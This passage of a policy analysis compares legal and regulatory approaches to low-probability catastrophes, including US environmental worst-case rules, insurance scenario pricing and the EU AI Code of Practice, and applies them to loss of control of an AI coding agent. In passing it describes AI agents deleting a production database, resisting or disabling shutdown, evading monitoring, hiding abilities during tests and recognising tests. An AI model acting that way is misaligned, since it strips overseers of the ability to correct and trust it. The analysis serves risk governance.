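*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. The table applies each level to the coding agent, using the names from *Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis* (Abrahamsson, 2000).

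| Level | What the analyst does | What the firm would write about Harm C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identifies the hazard | People could lose control of the agent |
| 1 | Describes the worst case | The result could be human extinction |
| 2 | Gives a plausible upper bound | The loss could reach €1 trillion |
| 3 | Gives a best estimate | The most likely loss next year is zero |
| 4 | Calculates probabilities | The chance of losing €1 trillion is one in a million a year |
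| 5 | Displays the uncertainty in the probabilities | That chance lies between one in a billion and one in 10,000 |

A plain list of harms is level 0. Level 3 is useless for a rare catastrophe because the catastrophe doesn't happen in almost every year, so the best estimate of the loss is zero. Calculating expected harm requires the probabilities of level 4, and Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves is level 5.

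The higher levels are more informative only if the analyst can supply the inputs. Abrahamsson recounts an exercise from 1988 to 1990 in which 11 European teams analysed the same ammonia store and reached very different risk estimates. If specialists disagree that much about a chemical store, a firm might reasonably stop at level 1 or 2 when assessing loss of control. Neither level requires a probability, although the word "plausible" in level 2 implies a rough judgement of one.

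### The American rule of 1978

The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, oversees the National Environmental Policy Act. In 1978 it issued regulations that bound all federal agencies, and one of them covered missing information. An agency that was writing an impact statement and lacked information about a significant harm had to take these steps:

1. Disclose the gap.
2. Obtain the information, if it was essential to a reasoned choice and the cost was not exorbitant.
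3. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to obtain the information, weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. If it went ahead, describe the worst case and say how likely or unlikely it was.

So the agency had to address likelihood, but it could do so in words, and it could not use a low likelihood as a reason to omit the description. The rule did not stop any project.

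The idea of describing uncertain harms was older than the rule. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission argued that it was too early to write a statement on its programme for a new type of reactor. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that an agency "need not foresee the unforeseeable" but could not avoid its duty by dismissing all discussion of the future as a "crystal ball inquiry". The court required reasonable forecasting, and the council itself added the worst case. The council later admitted in the Federal Register (1985) that its official record contained no reason for the choice. Apparently it had wanted to stop agencies from giving uncertain harms no weight.

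In one example from 1981 guidance, an agency that didn't know how many young fish a cooling-water plant would suck in had to consider the possible loss of the whole local fishery.

### Supertankers in Galveston Bay

An appeals court first interpreted the rule in *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, a case about an oil port in Texas. *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs* (McChesney, 1983) describes the dispute. The tankers that used Galveston Bay averaged 50,000 deadweight tons, and a few were as large as 150,000. The new port would admit ships of up to 320,000. The bay is part of one of the country's largest estuaries and supports fish, shellfish and millions of migratory birds that winter there. The Army Corps of Engineers approved the port without analysing what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in the bay. The Sierra Club and four other environmental groups sued.

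The trial court sided with the Corps because it thought such an analysis would be little more than guesswork. In January 1983 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, reversed. It held that the remoteness of a spill did not excuse the Corps from the analysis, because the rule already dealt with remoteness by having the agency indicate the probability. All parties agreed that a supertanker could lose its cargo and that the damage would be catastrophic.

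The judges required a projection only where the agency had some information to base it on, and they said courts should examine it less strictly than the rest of the statement. The Corps had such information in a model of how oil would spread in the first 24 hours, given the known tides and currents. The court suggested that the Corps should project further ahead.

The case suited the rule unusually well because a ship can't spill more oil than it carries. But McChesney noted that the court had set no limit on what a worst case must include. The ruling left unclear whether the Corps should also consider two supertankers colliding in a storm during the breeding season. The same problem arises with nuclear accidents, where the worst case could be a meltdown at night or one on a summer Saturday with the wind blowing towards a crowded beach.

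### Herbicides and the case against the rule

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, took the rule much further. The Bureau of Land Management was spraying herbicides in Oregon's forests. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the herbicides, but nobody had conclusive data on what dose was safe. The court ordered a worst-case analysis in 1983 and found the bureau's attempt inadequate in 1984. Although the bureau objected that no credible data linked the herbicides to cancer at any dose, it had to assume that they caused cancer, describe the consequences, and only then discuss how likely this was.

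Both sides in *Sigler* accepted that the accident in Galveston could happen, but in the Oregon herbicide case the parties disagreed about whether spraying could cause the harm at all. The court in the herbicide case treated the lack of proof of safety as sufficient reason to assume the worst.

By then, agencies and companies were asking the council to change the rule. Many complained that it had no stopping point, because an opponent can make any scenario worse by adding one more misfortune. The psychologist Paul Slovic, an expert on how people perceive risk, told the council that the rule had no apparent link to the disciplines that study uncertainty, and that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The council concluded that agencies were spending time and money on analyses that decision-makers did not find useful.

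Its first remedy was a probability threshold. Guidance it proposed in August 1983 would have required agencies to analyse the worst case only for "reasonably foreseeable" effects, a category that excluded effects with an extremely low probability.

Yost (1983) attacked the proposal in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*. Nicholas Yost, who had led the drafting of the 1978 regulations as the council's general counsel, argued that a probability threshold would exclude the very cases the rule was written for. If a reactor had a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, no sensible person would build it, and no special analysis would be necessary. Governments keep reactors out of city centres, he wrote, "not because of what will happen but because of what could happen".

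Yost also distinguished two meanings of "remote". An agency can ignore noise on an uninhabited island, which is remote because it bothers nobody. A supertanker losing its cargo is remote only because it is improbable. Nuclear regulators had long left the most severe class of reactor accident out of their impact statements as too unlikely, and changed this practice only after Three Mile Island.

As for the burden, federal agencies wrote impact statements for fewer than 500 projects a year. Yost counted fewer than five published court decisions on worst-case analysis in four years, but that figure soon went out of date. Masterman (1989), in *Worst Case Analysis*, cites a dozen from the Ninth Circuit alone.

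Masterman, a former official at the Environmental Protection Agency, criticized the rule but agreed with part of Yost's case. She wrote that the council had been wrong to equate probability with foreseeability. However, she argued that a worst case can be possible without being foreseeable if it rests on a long series of assumptions for which nobody has evidence. She also predicted that agencies would put their limited resources into worst cases that could survive a lawsuit instead of using better methods. She expected officials who received a page of conjecture to ignore it, with some justification, so the environment would count for less in their decisions.

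Yost showed that a threshold based on probability defeats the purpose of a worst-case analysis, but the Oregon cases showed that a rule with no threshold can force an agency to analyse a harm for which it sees no evidence. The council withdrew its proposal in February 1984 and looked for a threshold based on something other than probability.

### The replacement of 1986

The council's new rule, published in April 1986 and effective the following month, no longer required agencies to include a worst case. An agency that could not obtain important information instead had to say so, explain why the information mattered, summarise the existing credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible harm by methods that scientists generally accept.

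Under the new text, "reasonably foreseeable" harms still included catastrophic ones, "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and that it was not based on pure conjecture and stayed within the "rule of reason". Judges use that last phrase to mean that the Act requires only what common sense would.

In the Federal Register (1986), the council defined credible evidence as evidence "capable of being believed" and scientific evidence as evidence from methodical study, which can include economic, historical or sociological work. Scientists do not have to agree, and an agency must also report "responsible opposing views" that meet the same standard. The agency may then decide which view it finds most convincing.

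The new rule also dropped the requirement to indicate the probability of the harm. Some commenters on the draft wanted to keep it. The council replied that agencies could still give a probability, and encouraged them to do so when the figure was reasonably reliable and would help put the analysis in perspective. A statement under the 1986 rule might therefore describe a possible catastrophe and the evidence for it without giving its probability.

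The council insisted that the change would strengthen environmental protection. It had made the same claim for its 1985 draft, citing the gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984. Weiss (1988), in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, supported the amendment but doubted that it alone would make agencies write better statements.

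### The Supreme Court and the end of the common rule

The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses after 1986. It reasoned that the council could not abolish the duty, because the 1978 rule had only written down what the Act and earlier judgments already required. In one case, the Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in a valley in Washington State but did not know how the resort would affect a herd of migratory mule deer. The judges told the service to analyse the worst case, presumably the loss of the herd.

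The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1989, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*. It held unanimously that the Act does not require a worst-case analysis, that earlier judgments had not required one either, and that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reasons for changing its regulation. The justices wrote that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

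The clause about low-probability catastrophes then stood for more than three decades, but it was a regulation, so a later government could repeal it. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the 1977 order that the council had used as the basis for its power to bind other agencies. The council withdrew all its regulations under the Act that spring and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Each agency now follows its own procedures.

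Congress made the "reasonably foreseeable" limit firmer in 2023 by writing it into the Act itself, but the government-wide sentence that extended it to improbable catastrophes is gone. Agencies can keep that sentence in their own rules, but the Act does not require them to. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope of its impact statement.

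### Three meanings of "reasonably foreseeable"

This history matters for AI because many assessment forms borrow the phrase. People have used it in at least three ways, and each gives a different result for Harm C.

In the council's abandoned 1983 guidance, "foreseeable" meant "probable enough". Weiss read even the 1986 rule as a qualitative probability threshold. Older judgments give this reading some support. In a reactor case from the 1970s, an appeals court wrote that an event can be so improbable as to be "almost totally unworthy of consideration", but gave no figure. On this reading, the coding firm cannot say whether Harm C is foreseeable, because it does not know the harm's probability.

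Under the 1986 rule, a catastrophe is foreseeable if credible evidence supports it, whatever its probability. The firm can apply that test because it can collect the evidence without first agreeing on a probability.

Under the Department of Agriculture's current rules, the test is mainly how close the causal link is. Harm C is at the end of a long causal chain, so it would probably fail the test no matter how good the evidence was.

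A legislature that wants assessors to consider loss of control should therefore say which meaning it intends. Some drafters have chosen other wording, such as "foreseeable and material" risk in California's law on advanced AI.

### Loss of control under both rules

Neither rule was written for AI, and no court has applied either to a loss of control. But suppose a federal agency wanted to use the coding agent throughout its computer systems, and the law treated the possible harm like an oil spill.

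Under the 1978 rule, the agency would have to disclose that nobody knows the chance of Harm C or how to find it out. It would weigh its need for the agent against the possible harm and, if it went ahead, describe the worst case. If it followed *Sigler*, it would start from known facts, such as which systems the agent could reach, how many other organisations used the same model, and the damage done by earlier cyberattacks and computer failures. It could then project a scenario in which the agent locks administrators out of hospitals and ports. If it followed the Oregon cases, it might have to assume human extinction, because nobody has proved that the agent is safe. It would add that the probability was unknown, with guesses ranging from one in a billion to one in 10,000.

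Under the 1986 rule, most of the argument would be about the word "credible". The absence of proof that the agent is safe would no longer be enough. The agency would need positive evidence for each step towards the disaster:

- **The agent can do the damage.** Tests of its hacking skills would count, as would a record of the systems it can reach.
- **The agent might act against instructions.** Controlled experiments would count, and so would real incidents, such as the deleted production database.
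- **People might fail to stop it.** The agency could run exercises in which staff try to detect and shut down an agent that resists.
- **The harm would be very large.** Economists can estimate what it costs when hospitals, ports or payment systems stop working.

Evidence of this kind seems sufficient for a bounded loss of control, even though nobody has observed the full sequence.

Strict loss of control also requires that people never regain control. The evidence for this is mainly theoretical arguments and expert opinion. The Delphi panel implied a 17% chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which makes it hard to dismiss the whole subject as a fringe concern. But the panel's definition of catastrophe covered much smaller disasters, so the figure does not establish that the loss of control would be permanent. An agency that applied the 1986 rule fairly would probably have to report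 permanent loss of control as a responsible opposing view, but it could then say that it was not convinced.

| Scenario | 1978 rule, following *Sigler* | 1978 rule, following the Oregon cases | 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent locks administrators out of hospitals and ports | Include | Include | Include |
| People lose control permanently, and humanity dies out | Unclear, as there is little information to project from | Include | Report as a responsible opposing view |
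| A spell-checker ends civilisation | Leave out | Possibly include | Leave out |

The 1986 test gives the most sensible results in the table because it excludes the spell-checker without requiring a probability estimate. Its weakness is that the agency judges what is credible, and an agency that wants to use the agent has a reason to set the standard high. The test would also be better if the council had kept the sentence requiring agencies to say something about the odds.

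### The reasonable worst case

For each threat in the National Risk Register, British officials first write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event they consider plausible after setting aside highly unlikely variations. They then judge how likely that scenario is and how much harm it would do, and place it in the register's risk matrix. Touzet and colleagues call the approach semi-quantitative because officials attach numbers to judgements otherwise expressed in words. The scenario itself is level 2 on Paté-Cornell's scale.

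This lets officials stop adding misfortunes, such as the storm, the breeding season and the second supertanker, once the combination becomes far-fetched. It also gives hospitals, councils and the army one concrete event to prepare for.

But the method discards the most extreme outcomes before anyone has assessed them. A team writing a reasonable worst case for the coding agent might choose a week in which the agent disrupts the firm's customers, at a cost of €500 million. It could set aside the €1 trillion version as a highly unlikely variation. The matrix would then include a rating for the €500 million event but none for the larger one. The larger loss is 2,000 times as great, so if it were only 1,000 times less likely, the team would have left out two-thirds of the expected harm from the two events.

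A simple correction is to write two scenarios, one for planners to prepare for and one for the most severe outcome that credible evidence supports. The second does not need to appear in the matrix, but it shows readers how much worse the outcome could be than the event officials rated.

### Pricing an imagined attack

The US Treasury measures the severity of terrorist attacks that have never happened by describing an imaginary attack to insurers and asking what they would have to pay. It has done this in an annual "data call" since 2016. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers had no useful record from which to price terrorism coverage. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, under which the federal government pays most of an attack's insured losses above a certain threshold.

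The descriptions are very specific. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a light wind carries the contamination about ten kilometres to the north-east. Insurers can look up which buildings and workers they cover in that area and add up the claims.

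Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the government to do the same for AI. They report that all but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and that at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. The whole insurance programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. One earlier model of an attack on nuclear power plants estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

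The programme's future seems fairly secure. By late September 2026, both chambers of Congress had passed seven-year extensions, though they still disagreed about important thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

The data call separates severity from probability completely, because the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack has happened. *Dark Speculation* shows where the answer fits with a standard insurance model. If *N* disasters happen over a period, and the losses from them are *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on, the total loss is

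X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

If disasters occur at an average rate of λ a year, the expected loss per year is λ times the average *Z*. The data call gives a value of *Z* for one type of disaster but no value for λ.

An estimate of the loss can be useful even when the probability is unknown. Suppose insurers put the loss from a bounded loss of control at €1 trillion, and an emergency team that costs €50 million a year would reduce it to €900 billion. The team is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above one in 2,000 a year. The government still has to judge whether the chance is that high. Insurers might also discover that most of the damage comes from one source, such as hospitals without a backup system, which the government could fix however likely the disaster is.

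*Dark Speculation* goes further, proposing that one team write scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate both the losses and the probabilities. The separation matters because people who have spent weeks inventing a disaster may come to believe in it. By repeating the exercise, the two groups would gradually identify events that nobody had imagined before and that have not yet happened. This is a practical way to shrink Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios. The probabilities are the weak part of the proposal. Underwriters know far more than AI researchers about the cost of a ruined port, but they have no better evidence about how often an AI system will escape human control.

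The 2026 essay addresses the objection that AI disasters could be too large and too varied for the method, with one setting off another. It argues that the damage from an AI-assisted attack would often resemble damage that insurers already study, and that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001. It also predicts that underwriting will calm exaggerated fears, because it gives less weight to implausible scenarios. The existing data call cannot do that, because an insurer can price an attack without saying whether it is plausible.

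A loss-of-control scenario would be harder to write than a bomb scenario. In the 2026 data call, insurers may assume that cloud services return within 168 hours. For Harm C, the most important unknown is how long people would take to regain control, so the Treasury would have to price several durations. Insurers cannot price extinction, because nobody would be left to make or pay claims.

### Limits on intolerable risk

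Another approach is to decide in advance that some outcomes are unacceptable and prohibit whatever could lead to them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds above which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they reduced it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below the threshold.

Such a threshold can be a probability, like the limits for nuclear plants. For AI it is more often a condition that someone can check. The coding firm could bar any agent that can copy itself to outside computers from accessing the customer database. It could apply that rule without estimating the chance of Harm C, and a manager in a hurry could not get around the rule by arguing that the chance was small.

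Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries, and found that all five require firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events and use probabilities for the rest. Engineers can give such guarantees because they designed the machine and understand its parts. Nobody designs the inner workings of a large AI model this way, so its developer can rarely prove that it will never behave in a given way. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

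Until such systems exist, a limit of this kind only shifts the uncertainty to other judgments. The firm must test whether the agent can copy itself, and an agent that hides its abilities could pass. The firm must also decide which abilities to prohibit, which depends on how it thinks a disaster would probably unfold. Even so, a limit set in advance is harder to evade than an estimate.

### The precautionary argument

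The methods above describe a catastrophe or forbid it, but none explains why anyone should act on a danger whose probability is unknown. The usual justification is the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also appeals to the principle. Applied to the coding agent, the argument has four premises:

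1. If people lost control of the agent, the harm would be catastrophic and perhaps irreversible.
2. Credible evidence shows that this could happen, although nobody can say how likely it is.
3. The firm can take a precaution that would make it less likely or less harmful.
4. When the first three premises hold, and the precaution does not itself threaten comparable harm, the firm should take it without waiting for a probability.

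It follows that the firm should take the precaution, unless the precaution threatens comparable harm.

Few people dispute the first premise. The second repeats the 1986 test. Without it, the argument would apply even to a spell-checker. The third is an engineering claim that can be false. For example, a shutdown switch is not a precaution against an agent that can disable it.

The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and concerns the fourth premise. Every precaution has a worst case of its own. A government that delays a powerful AI system might delay a cure for a disease that kills millions, let a less careful country take the lead, or leave hospitals without the best defence against cyberattacks. If a credible worst case is enough to rule out an action, the principle rules out delaying the system as well as releasing it, and so on for every option, including doing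 nothing.

Defenders can answer that the two worst cases are often unequal. A government can end a mistaken delay, though it cannot bring back the people who died during it, while extinction is permanent. Defenders can also insist on the same standard of evidence for both fears, so that a vague fear of falling behind counts for no more than a vague fear of runaway machines.

These replies work well for small precautions. If the firm denies the agent access to servers it doesn't need, the worst likely result is some slower work, and the firm can restore access in an afternoon. The replies work much less well for a national ban on advanced AI, because both sides can describe a large, irreversible disaster supported by some evidence, and the government cannot choose between them without asking which disaster is more likely.

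## The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines features of impact assessments and risk assessments. A developer that signs it must examine loss of control, however unlikely that seems, and then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. But the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", and the decision to release a model depends mainly on what the model can do in tests.

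### Who has to follow the Code

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the EU. A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that use a model. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the certification company Nemko Digital, Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

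The Code is one way to show compliance with Article 55. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Independent experts prepared it, and the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies choose whether to sign and can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 55 applies either way, so a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

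The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Most of the 21 are too small for the chapter to matter to them, and the experts who chaired its drafting assumed it would apply to five to 15 companies. They warned that the computing threshold could capture hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

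The chapter applies to the company that develops a model and not to its customers, so the firm with the coding agent would have no duties under it. This partly solves the problem of 10,000 organisations that each dismiss a tiny risk, because the developer must consider the risk from the model as a whole. The chapter lists the number of business users and the model's access to tools among the possible sources of risk.

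The probabilities are much higher for the developer than for a single firm using the model. If 10,000 organisations used the model and their chances of Harm C were independent, the coding firm's three guesses would become annual probabilities of about 0.001%, 1% and 63%.

### Loss of control on a compulsory list

The *Safety & Security Chapter* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, reproduces the official text. The chapter contains ten commitments, divided into numbered measures.

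Under Measure 2.1, developers identify systemic risks in two ways. They compile their own list of possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and keep those they judge to be systemic. They must also include four risks that Appendix 1.4 specifies:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
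- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The appendix lists possible causes of loss of control, including deception, self-replication, resistance to goal changes, and AI models creating or improving other AI models on their own.

A developer can drop a danger from its own list by arguing that it is too improbable or too small to count as systemic. It can't drop loss of control this way, because that is one of the four specified risks, for which the appendix has no test of likelihood or foreseeability. The American rule of 1986 left each agency to judge whether credible evidence supported a catastrophic scenario, whereas the Code settles that question in advance for every developer in the case of loss of control.

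The chapter's recitals are introductory clauses that guide its interpretation. Under Recital 9, readers should consider the probability and severity of the harm when the meaning of the appendix is in doubt. This could usefully exclude trivial cases, such as Stix and colleagues' example of an AI system that cheats on a test. A developer might also cite the recital to exclude a far-fetched route to disaster, but could hardly use it to exclude loss of control altogether, because the appendix clearly includes that risk.

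### Scenarios, tests and models

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, but the developer chooses how many to write and how detailed to make them, and the text doesn't require a worst case. A developer could describe an agent that locks administrators out of a port for a week and omit the version in which people never regain control. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, could object that the set of scenarios was inappropriate, because the glossary defines "appropriate" by what is necessary to assess and reduce the risk. But it would have to argue this case by case.

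The developer then gathers evidence from tests of the model and from sources that do not depend on the particular model, such as incident records, forecasts and interviews with experts. Testers must use state-of-the-art techniques to bring out the model's full abilities and to minimise the chance that it deliberately underperforms. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days to test for most risks. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

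Measure 3.3 requires the developer to model each risk with state-of-the-art methods, starting from the scenarios. The glossary describes risk modelling as a structured way of specifying the pathways to harm, so the modelling need not produce a numerical estimate. A fault tree would qualify, and systems-theoretic process analysis presumably would too.

### The estimate

Under Measure 3.4, developers "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each risk. They cannot leave the cell blank, as the coding firm did, but they have a wide choice of formats. The table applies the measure's three example formats to the developer of the coding agent's model.

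| Format | Possible entry for loss of control | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| One verbal score | "Moderate" | Whether the harm is likely but limited, or unlikely but catastrophic |
| Verbal risk matrix | "Probability: unlikely. Impact: high" | How unlikely it is, and how large the loss would be |
| Numerical risk matrix | "0.001% to 63% a year. €1 trillion" | Where in the range the probability lies |

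A single verbal score loses the most information because it merges probability with severity, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's "small" rating for severe reactor accidents does. The verbal matrix separates the two but can still put very different dangers in the same cell. On the five-by-five grid described earlier, "unlikely" meant between 0.1% and 2% a year. A 1% chance of a €2 billion cyberattack and a 1% chance of a €1 trillion loss of control could both be rated "unlikely" with "high" impact, though the expected harm from the loss of control is 500 times as large.

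The Code also doesn't specify what period the probability covers. "Unlikely" might refer to the next six months or to the whole time the model is on the market.

Measure 3.4 also requires at least state-of-the-art estimation methods, so a critic could argue that one adjective is not enough. The argument is somewhat persuasive for cyberattacks, because Murray and colleagues have published an estimation method. It is weaker for loss of control, because modellers have not agreed on a method and the Code itself gives "moderate" as an example.

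The Code does more to control who produces the estimate. Measure 8.1 requires companies to assign responsibility for risk at every level of the organisation. One way to comply is to put risk assessment under an executive who is not in charge of research or products. That executive still works for the company. The Code requires outside testing of the model's behaviour, but it does not require anyone independent to check the probability estimate.

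### Capability-based risk tiers

Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define tiers for each risk "in terms of model capabilities". This differs from the approach of nuclear regulators, who compare a risk estimate with a limit. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not reached. They "may additionally incorporate" other things, including risk estimates and the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave.

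For some risks, a developer can use other criteria if capability tiers would be unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks. Loss of control is one of those four, so a developer could not manage it with a numerical limit alone, such as "no more than one in a million a year", but could add such a limit to its capability tiers. Koessler and colleagues recommended a similar approach.

Suppose the developer of the coding agent's model defines a tier for models that can evade monitoring in at least 20% of test attempts. Its new model does so in 8%. The Code requires a safety margin, so the developer treats 10% as the limit. The model is below that limit, so the developer classes it as not having reached the tier.

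The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, the tests failed to bring out its full ability, similar assessments have been wrong in the past, or someone gets round the safeguards. In the example, the margin is wide enough to cover a model that showed only half of its real ability.

It doesn't help if the developer put the tier in the wrong place. A model that evades monitoring in 8% of attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a deployed agent might have thousands of opportunities. Whether it would try depends on its propensities, which the tier may leave out. Leaving them out matters for loss of control, because a very capable model that reliably accepts correction may be safer than a weaker one that doesn't.

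Capabilities are still worth relying on because a company can measure them before release, outsiders can repeat the tests, and a manager who wants to launch the product cannot change a test score as easily as a guess. A low enough score is also evidence that catastrophe is improbable. If a model cannot write working software or plan beyond a few minutes, people are very unlikely to lose control of it. This inference becomes less reliable as models improve, particularly if they can recognise a test.

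### How much the estimate counts

The word "may" in Measure 4.1, read on its own, suggests that a developer can estimate a probability, record it, and then decide whether to release the model based on capability alone. In the example, the developer might record a 1% annual chance of a €1 trillion loss, an expected harm of €10 billion a year, and release the model because it scored 8% on a test.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a worked example of how to interpret the Code. It interprets the rules on who manages risk inside a company by examining their wording, then the surrounding text and related law, then their purpose. It also applies general principles of EU law, including *effet utile*, under which a provision should have a practical effect. The same method is useful for interpreting Measure 4.1.

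The Code gives developers less discretion than the word "may" suggests. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must "take into account at least" the information from the earlier analysis, which includes risk estimation. They must also justify how their risk tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

The surrounding text supports this reading. The chapter adopts the AI Act's definition of risk, so a developer that calls a risk acceptable is making a claim about both its probability and its severity. Under Commitment 3, one purpose of the analysis is to help determine whether a risk is acceptable. If developers could ignore the estimate when making that decision, Measure 3.4 would have little practical effect.

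A developer could reply that the drafters chose "may" on purpose, leaving tiers based on risk estimates optional because nobody can reliably estimate the risk of loss of control. The developer could add that EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and that it would be odd to let a guess override a careful test.

That reply is a reason why an estimate need not decide the matter, but it doesn't justify ignoring the estimate. On the most defensible reading, the developer in the example must explain why a 1% chance of losing €1 trillion is acceptable, and the test score alone is not enough. The safety margin may also have to be wider, because it must reflect uncertainty in the whole assessment. But the Code doesn't set a probability at which a developer must stop or specify how much weight the estimate should have, so a developer that has considered its estimate and given reasons can still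 go ahead.

Allowing developers to describe probabilities in words instead of numbers makes this weakness worse. The AI Office can ask a developer that writes "1% a year" why that risk is tolerable, but a developer that writes "unlikely" has little to explain. A company that expects difficult questions about its estimate therefore has a reason to choose the vaguest format available.

### The decision to proceed

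Under Measure 4.2, a developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, a restriction that American environmental law does not contain. Otherwise, the developer must first take appropriate measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

However, the prohibition depends on criteria that the developer wrote. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare between companies. Developers choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they need not disclose that these are choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. For loss of control,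 such a taxonomy could record whether a company considered permanent loss of control or only loss of control that people can contain.

Some companies' frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system and the company is considering advancing its own. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs, discussed these clauses at its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office emphasised that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

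The arithmetic supports the AI Office's caution. If ten developers each release a model with an independent 1% annual chance of a loss of control, the chance of at least one loss of control is about 9.6% a year, yet each developer could truthfully say that it had added no more than one percentage point. Measure 4.2 also contains no exception for competition, so a company that relies on such a clause must still show that its own model's risk is acceptable. It can hardly argue that its contribution is small without estimating a probability.

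### What the AI Office receives

The developer sends its conclusions to the AI Office in a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to describe how it made the decision. The developer must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For the coding agent's model, one condition might be that customers give it control of industrial machinery. If this happened, the developer would have to update the report.

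The report under Measure 7.3 includes the estimates and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. A "low" rating might mean that the model is harmless or that the company trusts its monitoring, and the comparison lets the AI Office see how much the rating depends on the monitoring.

The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it first sends an interim version. The interim version must contain the justification for accepting the risk but can omit the estimates. A model could therefore be on the market for about three weeks before the AI Office receives the estimated probability.

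The AI Office, which receives the report almost unredacted, is the outside "forum" that Metcalf and colleagues found missing from many assessments. Developers publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary need only describe the results at a high level. Outside experts may therefore never see the estimate for loss of control.

A forum also needs people who can judge what it receives. In 2025 the chairs of the drafting group called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. Before enforcement began, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, a reporter at Agence Europe.

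### Precaution and forecasts

Recital 7 appeals to the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess because they lack good data. Loss of control fits this description well. But the recital's only practical consequence is that developers should consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. Since Appendix 1.4 already names loss of control, the recital adds little to the identification of that risk. It does not tell developers to treat an unknown probability as high, or to withhold a model until the evidence improves. The recital could support an argument for a stricter safety margin, but would not be enough on its own.

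Measure 1.1 requires a developer to estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The developer must also state its assumptions and uncertainties.

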